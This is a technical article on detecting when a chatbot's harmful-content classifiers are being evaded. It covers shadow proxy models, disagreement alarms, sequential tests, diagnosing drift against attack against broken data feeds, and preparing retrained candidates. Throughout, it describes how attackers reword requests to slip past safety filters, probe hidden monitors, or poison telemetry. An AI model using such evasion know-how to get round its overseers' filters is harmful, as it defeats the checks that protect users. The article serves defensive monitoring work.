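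The same idea can serve as a yes-or-no test. An older method, black box shift detection, compares the distribution of a classifier's predictions on old and new inputs, so it also reacts to harmless changes. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a test for harmful changes. Detectron trains new classifiers to match the old labels but contradict the deployed model on a small batch of new inputs. In the training loss, one extra match on old data counts more than disagreement on the entire new batch, so the classifiers contradict the deployed model only where this doesn't make them worse on the old data. Each further classifier concentrates on the inputs that the previous ones failed to contradict. Detectron then repeats the process with a batch of old inputs that the models have not seen. If the classifiers contradict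 the deployed model much more often on the new batch, the new inputs probably lie outside the range that it learned to handle.

Detectron needs the old training data and a round of training for every check. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, which needs neither. D3M replaces the classifier's last layer with a probability distribution over possible last layers. For each batch of inputs, it draws many versions of the predictions, compares each with the average prediction, and records the highest disagreement rate. It first does this on batches of normal data, then flags any new batch whose rate is higher than 90% of the normal values.

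They compared the tests on three data sets where the classifier was known to perform worse on the new inputs. The table shows how often each test detected the problem from batches of 10 and 50 inputs.

| Test | Heart disease records (10 / 50) | CIFAR-10.1 images (10 / 50) | Camelyon17 tissue slides (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 13% / 46% | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
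| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |

D3M comes close to Detectron on images with less computation, but its results vary a lot between runs. On the heart disease records, its detection rate for batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. On hospital records, D3M correctly raised few alarms over several years in which the classifier's performance barely changed.

None of these tests would find the campaign of 400 exchanges in a random batch. The benchmarks draw the whole batch from the changed source, but the campaign is only one in 2,500 of the chatbot's exchanges, so a random batch of 50 would contain any of it only about 2% of the time. The tests are better suited to a change that affects a whole group of users, such as the launch in a new country, because the team can draw the batch from that group alone. They also assume that the correct label for each input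 stays the same, so they can't detect a change of policy. With a 10% false alarm rate, a daily test on one group would raise about 36 false alarms a year.

### The alarm rule

For small campaigns, counting disagreements over the full traffic works better. Sethi and Kantardzic give a simple alarm rule for their pair of visible and hidden models. They divide the training data into ten parts, train both models on nine, and measure the disagreement on the tenth. After doing this once for each part, they have ten rates, and the mean and standard deviation of these describe normal behaviour. In operation, they update a moving average after every input:

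new average = λ × old average + (1 − λ) × D

D is 1 if the models disagree on the input and 0 if they agree, and λ = (N − 1)/N for a chosen window size N. The alarm goes off when the average moves more than three standard deviations from the reference mean in either direction. A fall can matter too, for example if a fault has made a proxy pass everything.

The chatbot team needs to adapt the rule to its traffic. With disagreement on only 0.12% of exchanges, a window of 1,000 would contain about one disagreement, so the window size N should be nearer a full day's traffic. The reference data should be normal traffic that none of the models trained on, since models tend to agree more on examples they have learned. The team should also measure how much disagreement varies between whole days, because comparing random parts of the same data would miss that variation.

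If each exchange had an independent 0.12% chance of causing a disagreement, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about √1,200, or 35, from counting noise alone. Suppose the team measures D's disagreements on normal days and finds a standard deviation of 90. The remaining variation, √(90² − 35²) or about 83, comes from real variation in topics, users and languages. A three-sigma limit based on 35 would be 1,304, and ordinary days would exceed it about 45 times a year. The measured standard deviation gives a limit of 1,200 + 3 × 90 = 1,470.

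Suppose a campaign gets 400 harmful exchanges a day past the main model. If D flags all of them, the expected count is 1,600, and the alarm has about a 93% chance of going off on the first day. If D flags only 100, the expected count is 1,300, and the chance is about 3%. D has to flag 270 of the 400 for the chance to reach 50%. The chance of an alarm therefore depends on how much the proxy's failures differ from the main model's.

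The team can make the alarm more sensitive by counting disagreements in only one direction. In the example, D alone flags 800 of the 1,200 exchanges and the main model alone flags the other 400. Evasion adds only to D's count. If the real variation shrinks in proportion, that count has a standard deviation of about 62 and an alarm limit of 987, so D needs to flag only 187 campaign exchanges for an even chance of setting off the alarm.

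Averaging over several days makes a sustained campaign easier to detect. If the team gives each new day a weight of 0.25 and the past average 0.75, and the days vary independently, the average has a standard deviation of 34 and a limit of 1,302. If D flags 200 of a campaign's exchanges each day, the campaign has only a 22% chance of tripping the daily alarm on any given day, but it should push the average over its limit by the third day. Averaging is worse at detecting a one-day burst. If D flags all 400 exchanges in a burst, the average rises by only 100. The team can run both rules, but this will produce more false alarms.

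Thirty normal days give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a typical error of about 13%. If the true value is 90 and the team estimates 78, its limit will be 1,434 instead of 1,470, and false alarms will be more than three times as frequent. The team should recheck the estimate as more days accumulate. It must also measure the reference again whenever it changes a model or a threshold, and leave out any days when it later finds that an attack occurred. If weekends differ from weekdays, each needs its own reference.

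### How many false alarms to expect

If daily counts follow a normal distribution, a count exceeds the mean by more than three standard deviations on 0.135% of days. Five proxies checked once a day give 5 × 365 × 0.00135, or about 2.5 false alarms a year. Correlation between the proxies' counts doesn't change this expected number, but it makes alarms more likely to fall on the same days.

Suppose the team also splits the traffic into 20 segments, for example by language and account type, and watches each one separately. It would then run 100 checks a day and get about 49 false alarms a year. The actual number might be higher, because small counts exceed a three-sigma limit more often than a normal distribution predicts. A count that averages 60 and varies only through counting noise exceeds the limit about 0.2% of the time, which would give around 70 false alarms a year.

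Segments are still useful because a campaign often arrives through one part of the traffic. With 20 equal segments, D's normal count in each is 60. If the real variation is proportional to the count, the standard deviation is about 9 and the limit is about 86. The campaign in which D flags only 100 exchanges would not set off the overall alarm, but if it came through one segment, it would raise that segment's count to 160.

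The team can bring false alarms back down to about 2.5 a year with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false alarm probability among the checks. Dividing it by 20 moves the limit from 3 to about 3.8 standard deviations. In the segment example, the limit rises from 86 to 94, which the campaign would still easily exceed. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, note that the correction is too strict when checks overlap. For a classifier with two classes, a test on the probability of one class is the same as a test on the other, so correcting for two tests needlessly halves the false alarm rate.

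They set the level from data instead, running their detectors 100 times on random splits of normal data and choosing the level that only 5% of those runs exceeded. The chatbot team could likewise replay its alarm rule over past normal days and count the false alarms. This works for fairly loose limits. But a single proxy would exceed a three-sigma limit only about once in 740 normal days, so a team with a few months of history can't verify that limit directly and has to rely on the shape of the distribution.

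### Checking the same data repeatedly

A team that wants to catch an attack early may check the running figures every hour, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues illustrate this in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (2020) with 100 random numbers whose true mean is zero. They test whether the mean differs from zero after 20 numbers, again after 21, and so on up to 100. Each of the 81 tests has a 5% false alarm rate, but the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is about 23%. If the tests used separate data, the chance would be 98.4%.

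They also criticise an earlier drift detector that takes its limits from a mean and standard deviation under cross-validation, as the rule above does, because it doesn't seem to control the false alarm rate over repeated checks. They prefer to describe an alarm by its average run length, the average number of observations between false alarms. This is about 740 days for one proxy with a daily three-sigma check, and about a week for 100 daily checks, one for each of five proxies in each of 20 segments.

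One solution is the change point model developed by Ross and Adams. After each new observation, it divides the data so far at every possible point, compares the part before with the part after, and keeps the split with the largest difference. If that difference exceeds a limit, the method raises an alarm. The limit rises over time so that the chance of a false alarm at each step stays constant, provided there hasn't been one already. The method also estimates when the change happened, which helps the team look for a cause.

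Another option is a sequential test, which accumulates evidence and keeps its limit on false alarms however often the team looks. Suppose the team wants to detect a rise of 100 disagreements a day above D's normal 1,200, with a standard deviation of 90. It starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it each day by the likelihood of that day's count if the rise is real, divided by its likelihood if nothing has changed. For normally distributed counts, this factor simplifies to exp((count − 1,250)/81). If nothing has changed, the factor averages exactly 1, and by Ville's inequality the value has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. A day with 1,300 disagreements multiplies the value by 1.85, so a steady campaign at that level takes about eight days to reach 100.

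The drawback is that a normal day with 1,200 disagreements multiplies the value by 0.54, so after a quiet month the value is tiny and a new campaign would take weeks to bring it back up. The usual remedy, the CUSUM chart, resets the value to 1 whenever it drops below 1. The guarantee then limits how often false alarms occur, rather than the chance of ever having one. With an alarm level of 740, the average time between false alarms is at least 740 days, about the same as with the daily three-sigma check. The campaign from which D flags 100 exchanges a day would trip this alarm in about 11 days, compared with about 34 days on average for the daily check. These figures assume that the days are independent and that the team knows the true mean and spread.

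Sequential tests can also track errors directly when labels are available. Nguyen and colleagues mention a test for harmful shifts that needs the true labels, immediately or after a delay. The chatbot team could apply such a test to the false positives among the exchanges its reviewers check each day. For misses, the team has to rely on disagreement or on labels that arrive later.

### Running the proxies on a tenth of the traffic

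To save computing, the team might run its proxies on a random tenth of the exchanges. D would then normally disagree with the main model on 120 exchanges a day. The real variation shrinks in proportion, from 83 to 8.3, but the counting noise shrinks only to √120, or 11. Together they give a standard deviation of about 14, equivalent to 137 on full traffic, compared with 90 without sampling. The alarm limit becomes about 161. A campaign of 400 exchanges, all of which D would flag, adds only 40 to the sample, bringing the expected count to 160, so the chance of an alarm on the first day drops from 93% to about even.

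With the daily check, the team would therefore save 90% of the proxies' computing but lose nearly half its chance of catching this campaign on the first day. It can reduce that loss by running proxies C and E, which need almost no computing, on every exchange and sampling a tenth only for A, B and D. It should choose the tenth by a fixed calculation on the exchange's identifier, so that A, B and D process the same exchanges and the team can compare their answers.

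## Working out whether an alarm means drift, attack or broken data

Proxy D, which uses another company's base model, normally disagrees with the main model on about 1,200 exchanges a day, and the alarm limit is 1,470. If the count reaches 1,600, attackers may have found a wording that gets past the main model, users may have taken up a topic that the two models judge differently, or a software release may have damaged the text that one of them reads. The team has to know which, because retraining on damaged text would build the fault into the next model, and repairing a data feed would not stop attackers.

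The team should start with the cheapest checks. A program can inspect the feeds and features in minutes, and the team can see from the log which proxies disagree, in which direction, on whose traffic and since when. The team should pay reviewers to label exchanges only after these checks.

### Checking the feeds and features

On 18 November 2025, the network company Cloudflare spent about three hours on a fault that its engineers at first took for an attack. Its bot detection uses a machine learning model, and a file listing the model's features goes out to the whole network every few minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to database permissions made the query that builds this file return duplicate rows. The model normally uses about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past the limit of 200 in the software that routes customers' traffic, and that software crashed.

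The failure looked like an attack because it came and went. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence. The permissions change took effect at 11:05, the first customers saw errors more than 15 minutes later, and engineers stopped the distribution of new files at 14:24.

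Customers on an older version of the routing software saw no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero, so those who blocked suspected bots also blocked many real visitors. A safety filter could likewise give every exchange the same low score without any error message.

After an alarm, the chatbot team should therefore list every release and configuration change from the preceding hours, including those that seem unrelated to the model. It should also compare each feature with the same hour a week earlier, checking how many values are missing, how many are identical, and whether any fall outside the possible range. The team should check the log in the same way, since a proxy that changed version or lost its longest inputs can raise the count by itself.

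Two further tests help locate a fault. The team can store 500 exchanges with known scores and run them through all six models every hour. Live traffic can't affect these scores, so if they change by more than the small differences the software causes near ties, the fault is in the models or the software that runs them. The team can also rebuild the features of a few hundred recent exchanges from the original records and score them again. If the main model's decisions change, the live feed gave it bad data.

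### Reading the pattern of disagreement

If the feeds look sound, the next step is to check which proxies disagree with the main model more than usual. Evasion by rewording should raise the counts for C, which uses account and timing features, and for E, the probe on the chatbot's activations. It should hardly affect A's count, because A differs from the main model only in its random seed and will probably miss the same wording. Ordinary drift is more likely to raise A's count too, because copies with different seeds tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. If only B's count rises, the cause may be a change in the past six months that B's older data doesn't cover, or tampering with the newer data. If all five counts jump together, the main model is the first thing to check, since every count compares a proxy with it.

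Some faults look like evasion. Suppose a release stops passing the text to the classifiers. The main model, A, B and D lose their input and pass nearly everything, so they agree with one another. C and E still flag harmful exchanges, as they would if attackers were rewording requests. The number of harmless exchanges flagged can separate the two cases. The main model normally flags 900 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges a day. If attackers reword 300 of the requests it used to catch, it flags 600 harmful exchanges and still about 1,000 harmless ones. If the text is missing, both numbers fall.

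The direction of the disagreement also helps identify the cause. Evasion adds only to the exchanges that D flags and the main model passes, so a 400-exchange campaign that D catches in full would raise their number from the usual 800 to 1,200. Drift can also raise the number that only the main model flags. A broken feed can raise either number, depending on the fault. For example, if the account-age field reads zero for everyone, C treats every user as new and may flag thousands of exchanges that the main model passes.

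A rise in harmful requests that the main model still recognises may not trigger the disagreement alarm. If a news event triples harmful exchanges from 1,000 to 3,000 a day and every model keeps its usual recall, D's disagreements rise only from 1,200 to 1,380, which is below the alarm limit, but the main model's flags nearly double, from 1,900 to 3,700. The team should therefore check the number of flags alongside the disagreement count.

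The log can also show where the extra disagreements come from and when they began. A broken feed usually affects everyone served by one software version, server or region, starting the minute of a release. An attack campaign tends to come from a limited group of accounts that send similar messages. Drift usually involves many unrelated users and develops over days or weeks.

| Evidence | Ordinary drift | Evasion | Broken feed |
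|---|---|---|---|
| Feature values | Shift but remain plausible | Mostly normal | Missing, constant, duplicated or impossible |
| Proxies that disagree more | Several, often including A | Those with other inputs or another base model (C, E, perhaps D) | Those that lost an input, or those that kept one the main model lost |
| Direction | Either or both | Proxy flags, main model passes | Depends on which model lost its input |
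| Traffic affected | Many unrelated users, one topic or language | Limited group of accounts, similar messages | One version, server or region |
| Start | Days or weeks | Hours, perhaps after quiet testing | Minutes after a release |
| Labels on the new disagreements | Mixed, often mostly harmless | Mostly harmful | Mixed; the disagreements disappear when the team rebuilds the features |

The columns overlap in several places. A launch in a new country causes ordinary drift, but it begins on one day and in one region, like a broken feed. An intermittent fault can look like an attack, as happened at Cloudflare. An attack can look like drift if its traffic grows slowly, or like a regional server fault if the attackers rent accounts in one region. A change in the operator's policy may produce none of these patterns. The table helps the team decide which cause to check first, but the team usually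 needs labels to confirm it.

### Labelling a small sample

Harmful exchanges are so rare that labelling random traffic is wasteful, but they are much more common among the disagreements. Under the earlier assumptions, about 45 of the 800 exchanges that only D flags on a normal day are harmful, or 6%. With the 400-exchange campaign, it is 445 of 1,200, or 37%. If the extra 400 were harmless messages about a new topic, it would be 45 of 1,200, or 4%. Labelling 100 exchanges drawn at random from this list would therefore find about 37 harmful ones in an attack and about four in harmless drift, and chance is very unlikely to make the two cases look alike.

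Sethi and Kantardzic propose using up to half of the labelling budget on exchanges where the models disagree and the rest on exchanges where they agree. They tested this on an artificial stream in which 5% of inputs were malicious. After an alarm, the system collected 500 inputs and had 25 of them labelled. With random selection, about one of the 25 (4%) was malicious, compared with about 12 (48%) with their method. Over the stream, their method had an F-measure, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for random selection.

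The half of the sample drawn from agreements is a control. It can show reviewers that harmless traffic has changed, but harm is so rare in the chatbot service that a few dozen agreements will almost never include a harmful exchange that both models missed. Reviewers are more likely to find these shared misses among exchanges that only one model scores near its threshold.

### The shadow fit

Once the team has recent labels, it can train a lightweight "shadow" model on only a recent window of data and compare it with the deployed model, as Katz (2026) recommends in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. If both do badly, the problem may be in the features, the labels or the pipeline that joins them. If the shadow model does much better, conditions have changed and the deployed model is out of date. The shadow model can be just a new last layer on the existing model or a correction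 to its scores.

In the chatbot case, the team could label 2,000 exchanges from the past week, mostly disagreements, fit a new last layer on half of them and compare it with the main model on the other half. Suppose the main model gets 300 of the 1,000 test exchanges wrong. If the new version gets 290 wrong, retraining on recent examples has hardly helped, and the team should check the feeds and the labelling instructions again. If it gets 80 wrong, the recent examples contain a pattern that the main model hasn't learned. These error rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, because the team deliberately chose difficult exchanges.

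Katz's article is a conceptual piece from the forecasting field, with no experiments. The test can mislead in a security setting because an attack, like drift, is a real change in the messages. If the labelled week contains the campaign, the shadow model learns its wording and does much better, as it would after harmless drift. The test shows that retraining can help, but the team still needs the accounts, the messages and the labels to identify an attacker.

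A broken feed can also make the shadow model look better. If the account-age field has read zero all week, a production model that uses the field will treat every user as new, while a shadow model fitted to that week's data will ignore the field and rely on other features. The shadow model then scores better even though users haven't changed. Promoting it would leave the service with a filter that still ignores a useful feature after somebody repairs the feed. This is the main reason to check the feeds before fitting anything.

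Both models can also do badly because the window is too small to learn from. The shadow model can do well because the labels are consistently wrong: if reviewers follow a mistaken instruction, a model trained on their labels will reproduce the mistake and score well on those labels. A second group of reviewers would expose the mistake by labelling a few dozen of the same exchanges without seeing the first group's answers.

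Katz also suggests retraining before the evidence is complete if the probability of a real shift exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of staying out of date. In his example, an unnecessary retraining costs about $1,000 and a stale model costs $500 a day. If the team expects the model to stay stale for ten days, staleness costs $5,000 and the threshold is 20%. He advises raising the assumed probability of a shift around known events such as product launches and policy changes, and requiring stronger evidence in quiet periods. The team should therefore suspect drift sooner if an alarm comes in the week of the new country's launch than in an ordinary week. The rule suits an attack less well, because an attacker can increase the daily cost at will.

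### Predict-Detect and its simulated attacks

Sethi and Kantardzic's hidden model is part of Predict-Detect, their system for detecting attacks and recovering from them. The system first ranks the features by how well each one separates the classes on its own, using the F-value from analysis of variance. It then assigns them alternately to a visible prediction model and a hidden detection model, because a random split could give one model most of the useful features. Each model still receives the complete input, but during training the system replaces the other model's features with a fixed default value, so the model learns to ignore them.

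The system requests labels only when the disagreement between the two models moves more than three standard deviations from normal. It then collects a batch of new inputs, has an expert label them and measures the visible model's accuracy on them. If accuracy has dropped more than three standard deviations below its reference level, the system confirms the attack and retrains both models on the labelled batch. Otherwise it discards the alarm. When retraining, the system can keep the same division of features or reassign them, though reassigning them may expose hidden features to attackers.

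No public data set contains attackers who respond to a particular classifier, so Sethi and Kantardzic simulated them. Their attacker sent test inputs to the visible model, kept those the model accepted, and produced many variations on them. Before attacking, it trained a set of models on the test results and dropped variations on which those models disagreed. Each stream had 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. The attacker began testing after 1,000 inputs, at a rate low enough to avoid an alarm, and began the attack after 10,000.

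They compared five responses on four data sets: artificial data, mouse movements by people and bots (CAPTCHA), phishing websites, and handwritten digits. The uncertainty monitor raises an alarm when a group of classifiers disagrees on more of the inputs. The table shows accuracy over the whole stream.

| Response | Artificial | CAPTCHA | Phishing | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
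| Uncertainty monitor | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.5% | 71.7% |
| Hidden model, features kept | 85.4% | 97.4% | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| Hidden model, features dealt again | 93.7% | 96.5% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| Accuracy tracking with every label | 95.7% | 97.7% | 93.8% | 95.6% |

The 68.9% accuracy on the phishing stream understates the damage, because half of the stream came before the attack. If the model was about 94% accurate until then, it was right on about 44% of later inputs. The hidden model limited the loss while using labels for 4.2% of the phishing stream with the old features and 2.5% with new ones. The uncertainty monitor never raised an alarm on the four data sets, because the attacker had discarded the doubtful inputs and the monitor's classifiers agreed on the rest.

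In a longer test with five successive attacks, the hidden-model system averaged 93.1% to 94.7% accuracy on the phishing data, against 50.7% with no response. When it kept the old features, it raised six or seven alarms for the five attacks in three of the four data sets, so some were false. When Sethi and Kantardzic reserved only 10% of the important features for the hidden model, accuracy hardly changed, but false alarms increased on the phishing and digits data. They recommend reserving 25% to 50%.

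The experiments are a weaker test than the accuracy figures suggest. The data sets had between 500 and 11,055 examples, so a stream of 20,000 inputs repeated many of them, and the legitimate inputs came from the same data that had trained the models, which makes a rise in disagreement easy to see. Half of the inputs were malicious, compared with one in 1,000 in the chatbot case. Legitimate traffic never changed and no feed broke, so the experiments show that the system can detect a simulated attack, but not that it can tell an attack from drift or broken data.

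Splitting the features also lowers accuracy. Sethi and Kantardzic trained one model on all the phishing features, and it was 96.3% accurate. When they trained two models on separate halves of the features, the weaker one was 92.1% accurate. On a spam data set with 499 features, the drop was only 0.3 points. The chatbot team avoids most of this drop because C relies on account features that the main model never used.

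### Disagreement in malware detection

Security researchers had already used disagreement between models on real files. In *When a Tree Falls* (2016), Smutz and Stavrou tested a detector of malicious PDF documents that takes a vote among 1,000 decision trees. An ordinary vote calls a document malicious above 50%. They instead labeled a document "uncertain" if between 25% and 75% of the trees voted "malicious", and sent it for other analysis. Unlike in a shadow ensemble, the disagreeing models here are the ones that make the decision, but the reasoning is similar. Trees trained on different features and examples tend to disagree on inputs that are far from all their training examples.

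On 100,000 documents from a real network, 273 of them malicious, the better of two versions of the detector identified all 273 malicious documents and gave an uncertain answer on 0.46% of the harmless ones. Smutz and Stavrou then reproduced an earlier study's attacks, which disguised 100 malicious documents as harmless. Of these, 84 got past this version with the ordinary vote. When it could also answer "uncertain", seven got past and 92 went to further analysis. Narrowing the uncertain range to between 35% and 65% let 12 through and reduced the share of harmless documents marked uncertain to 0.26%.

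The same rule helped to choose training data. Starting from the weaker version of the detector, Smutz and Stavrou scored 10,000 new documents and labelled only the 200 that received more than 25% of the votes. Retraining with those 200 raised the share of harmless documents that the detector confidently cleared from 98.3% to 99.8%, matching the result of labelling all 10,000. However, 14 of the 273 malicious documents dropped slightly below 50%, though they stayed in the uncertain range.

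An attack can appear in an entirely different signal. In 2018, Parikh, Stewart and Treit described artificial traffic that reached Microsoft's antivirus service and was meant to build up a good reputation for a digital certificate, the signature that identifies a program's publisher. The senders had guessed that time, traffic and certificates were important features. *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), the abstract of Parikh, Stewart and Treit's Black Hat talk, describes attempts to make malware look harmless by sending fake telemetry, the usage data that the service learns from.

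The tampering first showed up as a large share of traffic that the service hadn't classified. It targeted Windows 8, so comparing operating system versions helped isolate it. While investigating, the team also found attacks that used few files or unsigned ones. It then built more models with additional features to filter the fake traffic out of the training data. This is a reason for a shadow ensemble to count exchanges that receive no score, separately for each model and segment. A disagreement rate leaves them out, and an engineer could easily mistake them for a broken feed.

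In the talk, Parikh and colleagues also described a small attack in Canada that reached most of its targets within five and a half hours, which leaves little time to investigate. For one malicious file, three of the component models that returned a score gave it between 0.06 and 0.08, and a fourth gave it 0.99. The average of the four would be about 0.3, below a threshold of 0.5. The only model that disagrees can be the one that is right, so an investigator shouldn't dismiss an alarm because four of the five proxies don't show a problem.

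### When an attack carries over to the proxies

None of this works if inputs that get past the main model also get past the proxies. For an even chance of an alarm on the first day, D must flag 270 of the campaign's 400 exchanges, so at most about a third can get past it. With the one-sided count, D must flag only 187, so at most a little over half can get past it.

Smutz and Stavrou provide an unusually direct measurement, although they weren't testing a proxy. The two versions of their PDF detector used the same features but different training data. The attackers knew the features, training data and design of the version they targeted, and it classified 95 of their 100 documents as harmless under the ordinary vote. The other version classified 84 of the same documents as harmless, so different training data alone stopped only 16. In the chatbot campaign, a proxy that flagged 16% would add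 64 disagreements a day, too few to set off the alarm.

The scores look better for the defenders, because the second version gave most of the 84 documents between 25% and 50% of the votes, a range where real harmless documents rarely fall. A team that watched only yes-or-no decisions would miss this.

Giving each classifier different features helped more than giving it different examples. Smutz and Stavrou combined 100 simple classifiers and tested them against an attack that had easily beaten a single classifier of the same kind. The group caught none of the 200 attack documents when each classifier learned from a random part of the examples but used all the features. It classified 191 as malicious or uncertain when each used a random 10% of the features. They chose 10% after trying several values on the same attacks, so a new attack might evade detection more often.

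Using different features doesn't help if they all depend on the same earlier step. In another set of attacks, the attackers placed a malicious document inside a compressed part of a harmless one. The detector didn't decompress that part, and its two versions let through 93 and 81 of 100 such files. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the inner document, both versions recognised it with near certainty. In the chatbot service, if the same program shortens or cleans the text for the main model, A, B and D, none of the four can use anything that the program loses. E reads the chatbot's activations and C doesn't read the text, so neither depends on that program.

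Hidden features also have to be useful. *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2015), an earlier report on the same detector, describes attackers who knew only 135 of its 202 features and still built a copy with nearly identical scores. None of the 67 unknown features ranked among the 20 most useful, so keeping them secret gave almost no protection. To avoid this, Predict-Detect ranks the features before dividing them, so that the hidden set includes useful ones.

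Shu and colleagues summarise several earlier studies of evasion, and the results are mostly discouraging for defenders. Papernot and colleagues found that attackers can train their own model, craft inputs that fool it, and use them successfully against a target they know little about, even an ensemble. In a study by He and colleagues, an attacker who adapted to a defence made of several weak ones could defeat the combination. Kariyappa and colleagues had more success by training models so that a change which misleads one tends not to mislead another, but they tested attacks carried over from other models.

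Recent evidence is mixed. Language models from different companies share errors on ordinary questions, which suggests that attacks might also transfer between them, though none of the 2025 and 2026 studies described earlier measured this. The low correlation between Anthropic's probe and its text classifiers favours E over D for detecting attacks, but the attackers in that test were trying to defeat the whole system and had no reason to fool one part while another could still detect the attack.

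How much an attacker knows about the defence matters at least as much. In Predict-Detect, the attacker knows the full list of features but not which ones the hidden model uses. An attacker who guesses that a hidden model exists could imitate legitimate users in every respect, including those that seem not to matter. This is harder, and it may be impossible for a harmful request, which has to remain harmful. C is more exposed, because attackers can use old accounts with ordinary habits.

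Results against unsuspecting attackers can therefore be misleading. The 2016 tests used documents from studies that predate the uncertain range, so nobody had designed them to avoid it. Sethi and Kantardzic's simulated attacker avoided uncertainty and defeated an alarm that relied on disagreement within a visible group of classifiers. That comparison supports keeping the proxies hidden and implies that the 2016 figures would be worse against an attacker who aimed for agreement.

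Withholding a proxy's scores is not enough to keep it hidden. If the service blocks accounts a few minutes after a proxy alone has flagged them, attackers can learn from the blocks what it responds to. Microsoft points out that when models run in the cloud, attackers must either give up testing or test where the defender can watch them and react. The chatbot team can therefore review accounts that send many slight variations of one request, even if no disagreement count has risen yet.

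The team can measure carry-over directly by hiring testers to get harmful requests past the main model and counting how many of the successful ones each proxy flags. It should repeat the test with people who know that hidden proxies exist and what kinds of input they might use, but who never see the proxies' outputs. If D flags 80% of the first group's successes and 40% of the second's, the team should use 40% for campaigns by informed attackers. D would then flag 160 of 400 exchanges, short of the 187 it needs for an even chance of raising an alarm on the first day.

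## Preparing a retrained candidate for a fair comparison

An alarm shows that something has changed, and the labelled sample that follows may show that the main model now makes more mistakes, but neither shows that a retrained model would make fewer. A model retrained on too few recent examples, or on examples that attackers supplied, may be worse than the old one. The team could instead roll back or watch more closely. If it chooses to retrain, the candidate needs a fair test before it receives any live traffic.

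Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, tested whether stronger drift alarms predict more useful updates to network intrusion detectors, which classify connections as harmless or as attacks. At each of 250 alarms, they compared how strongly the drift detector reacted with how much the retrained model improved on the old one. The correlation was close to zero (−0.01 to 0.05). The old model's recent accuracy was a much better predictor, with a correlation of about −0.7, meaning that retraining tended to help more when the old model had been doing worse. Part of this correlation arises because a failing model leaves more room for improvement.

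### Preprocessing and the amount of training data

The main experiments simulate gradual change in streams of 100 batches, each with 128 connections, half of them attacks. Over the first 80 batches, the mix moves steadily from the traffic the old model learned to traffic with a new kind of attack. After three alarms in a row, the system trains a candidate on a sample of current traffic. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues compared always promoting the candidate with never updating, over 30 random seeds. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless connections that the model passes.

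In Fernández-Barrios and colleagues' original set-up, candidates had two disadvantages. Before classifying a connection, the system rescales each feature using its mean and standard deviation, then compresses the results into eight numbers. Candidates had to use the rescaling and compression fitted to old traffic, even if typical values had since changed. They also had a smaller training set, with 512 examples of each class compared with the old model's 2,000. The researchers removed these disadvantages one at a time.

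The table's results are in points of balanced accuracy. The first four columns of figures compare always promoting with never updating, and the last shows how much the larger training set added under drift. Candidates had 512 examples per class in the two preprocessing columns and their own preprocessing in the other three.

| Data set | Drift, inherited preprocessing | Drift, own preprocessing | No drift, 512 per class | No drift, 2,000 per class | Gain from 2,000 over 512, drift |
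|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | +6.31 | +7.21 | −1.70 | +0.19 | +0.53 |
| UNSW-NB15 | +1.39 | +2.55 | −0.65 | −0.02 | +1.67 |
| ToN-IoT | −4.95 | +1.03 | −0.24 | −0.01 | +0.38 |

Promotion seemed harmful on ToN-IoT when candidates inherited their preprocessing. The median stream lost 2.4 points, but the average loss was partly due to seven of the 30 streams that lost more than ten points because a promoted candidate's performance collapsed. When each candidate had its own preprocessing, the average loss became a gain. The original loss under drift also appeared only with a support vector machine, a fragile type of classifier, and not with random forests, logistic regression or a small neural network.

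In the tests without drift, the system proposed candidates at random moments. Those trained on 512 examples per class did worse than the model they replaced, while those trained on 2,000 did about as well. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues point out that similar performance is expected when a candidate is trained on the same amount of the same data, since it is nearly a copy of the old model.

Under drift, the extra examples helped on all three data sets, but the gain on ToN-IoT was less than the half point that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest difference that matters. Most of the improvement came from fewer false positives. On UNSW-NB15, for instance, the false positive rate fell from 31.2% to 27.5%, while recall dipped from 97.9% to 97.5%. They acknowledge that these detectors are far from usable in production. A detector with a 27% false positive rate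 would flag about 270,000 harmless exchanges a day in the chatbot service.

The chatbot team should therefore build and test the candidate as a complete pipeline. If the main model's text-cleaning step deletes the characters of a newly added country's alphabet, a candidate with the same step can't learn from messages in that alphabet, however many the team labels. The candidate also needs roughly as much training data as the main model had, so the 2,000 exchanges labelled after an alarm are unlikely to be enough on their own.

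Adding old examples is the obvious way to make up the number, but it can worsen performance. When Fernández-Barrios and colleagues retrained on half old and half recent data, the result on UNSW-NB15 was about two points worse than with recent data alone. In their simulation, however, the old traffic never returned. Attackers on a chatbot can reuse last year's wording, and a filter retrained only on recent data may miss it, a risk the experiment doesn't measure.

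### The case for and against a validation gate

A validation gate blocks a candidate unless it does well enough on labelled examples. The simplest one that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tried used 32 recent connections, 16 of them attacks, and promoted the candidate if it was at least as accurate as the old model. A strict version also rejected ties. Misclassifying one more connection lowers balanced accuracy by about three points, so the gate can catch a bad candidate but can't measure a half-point difference.

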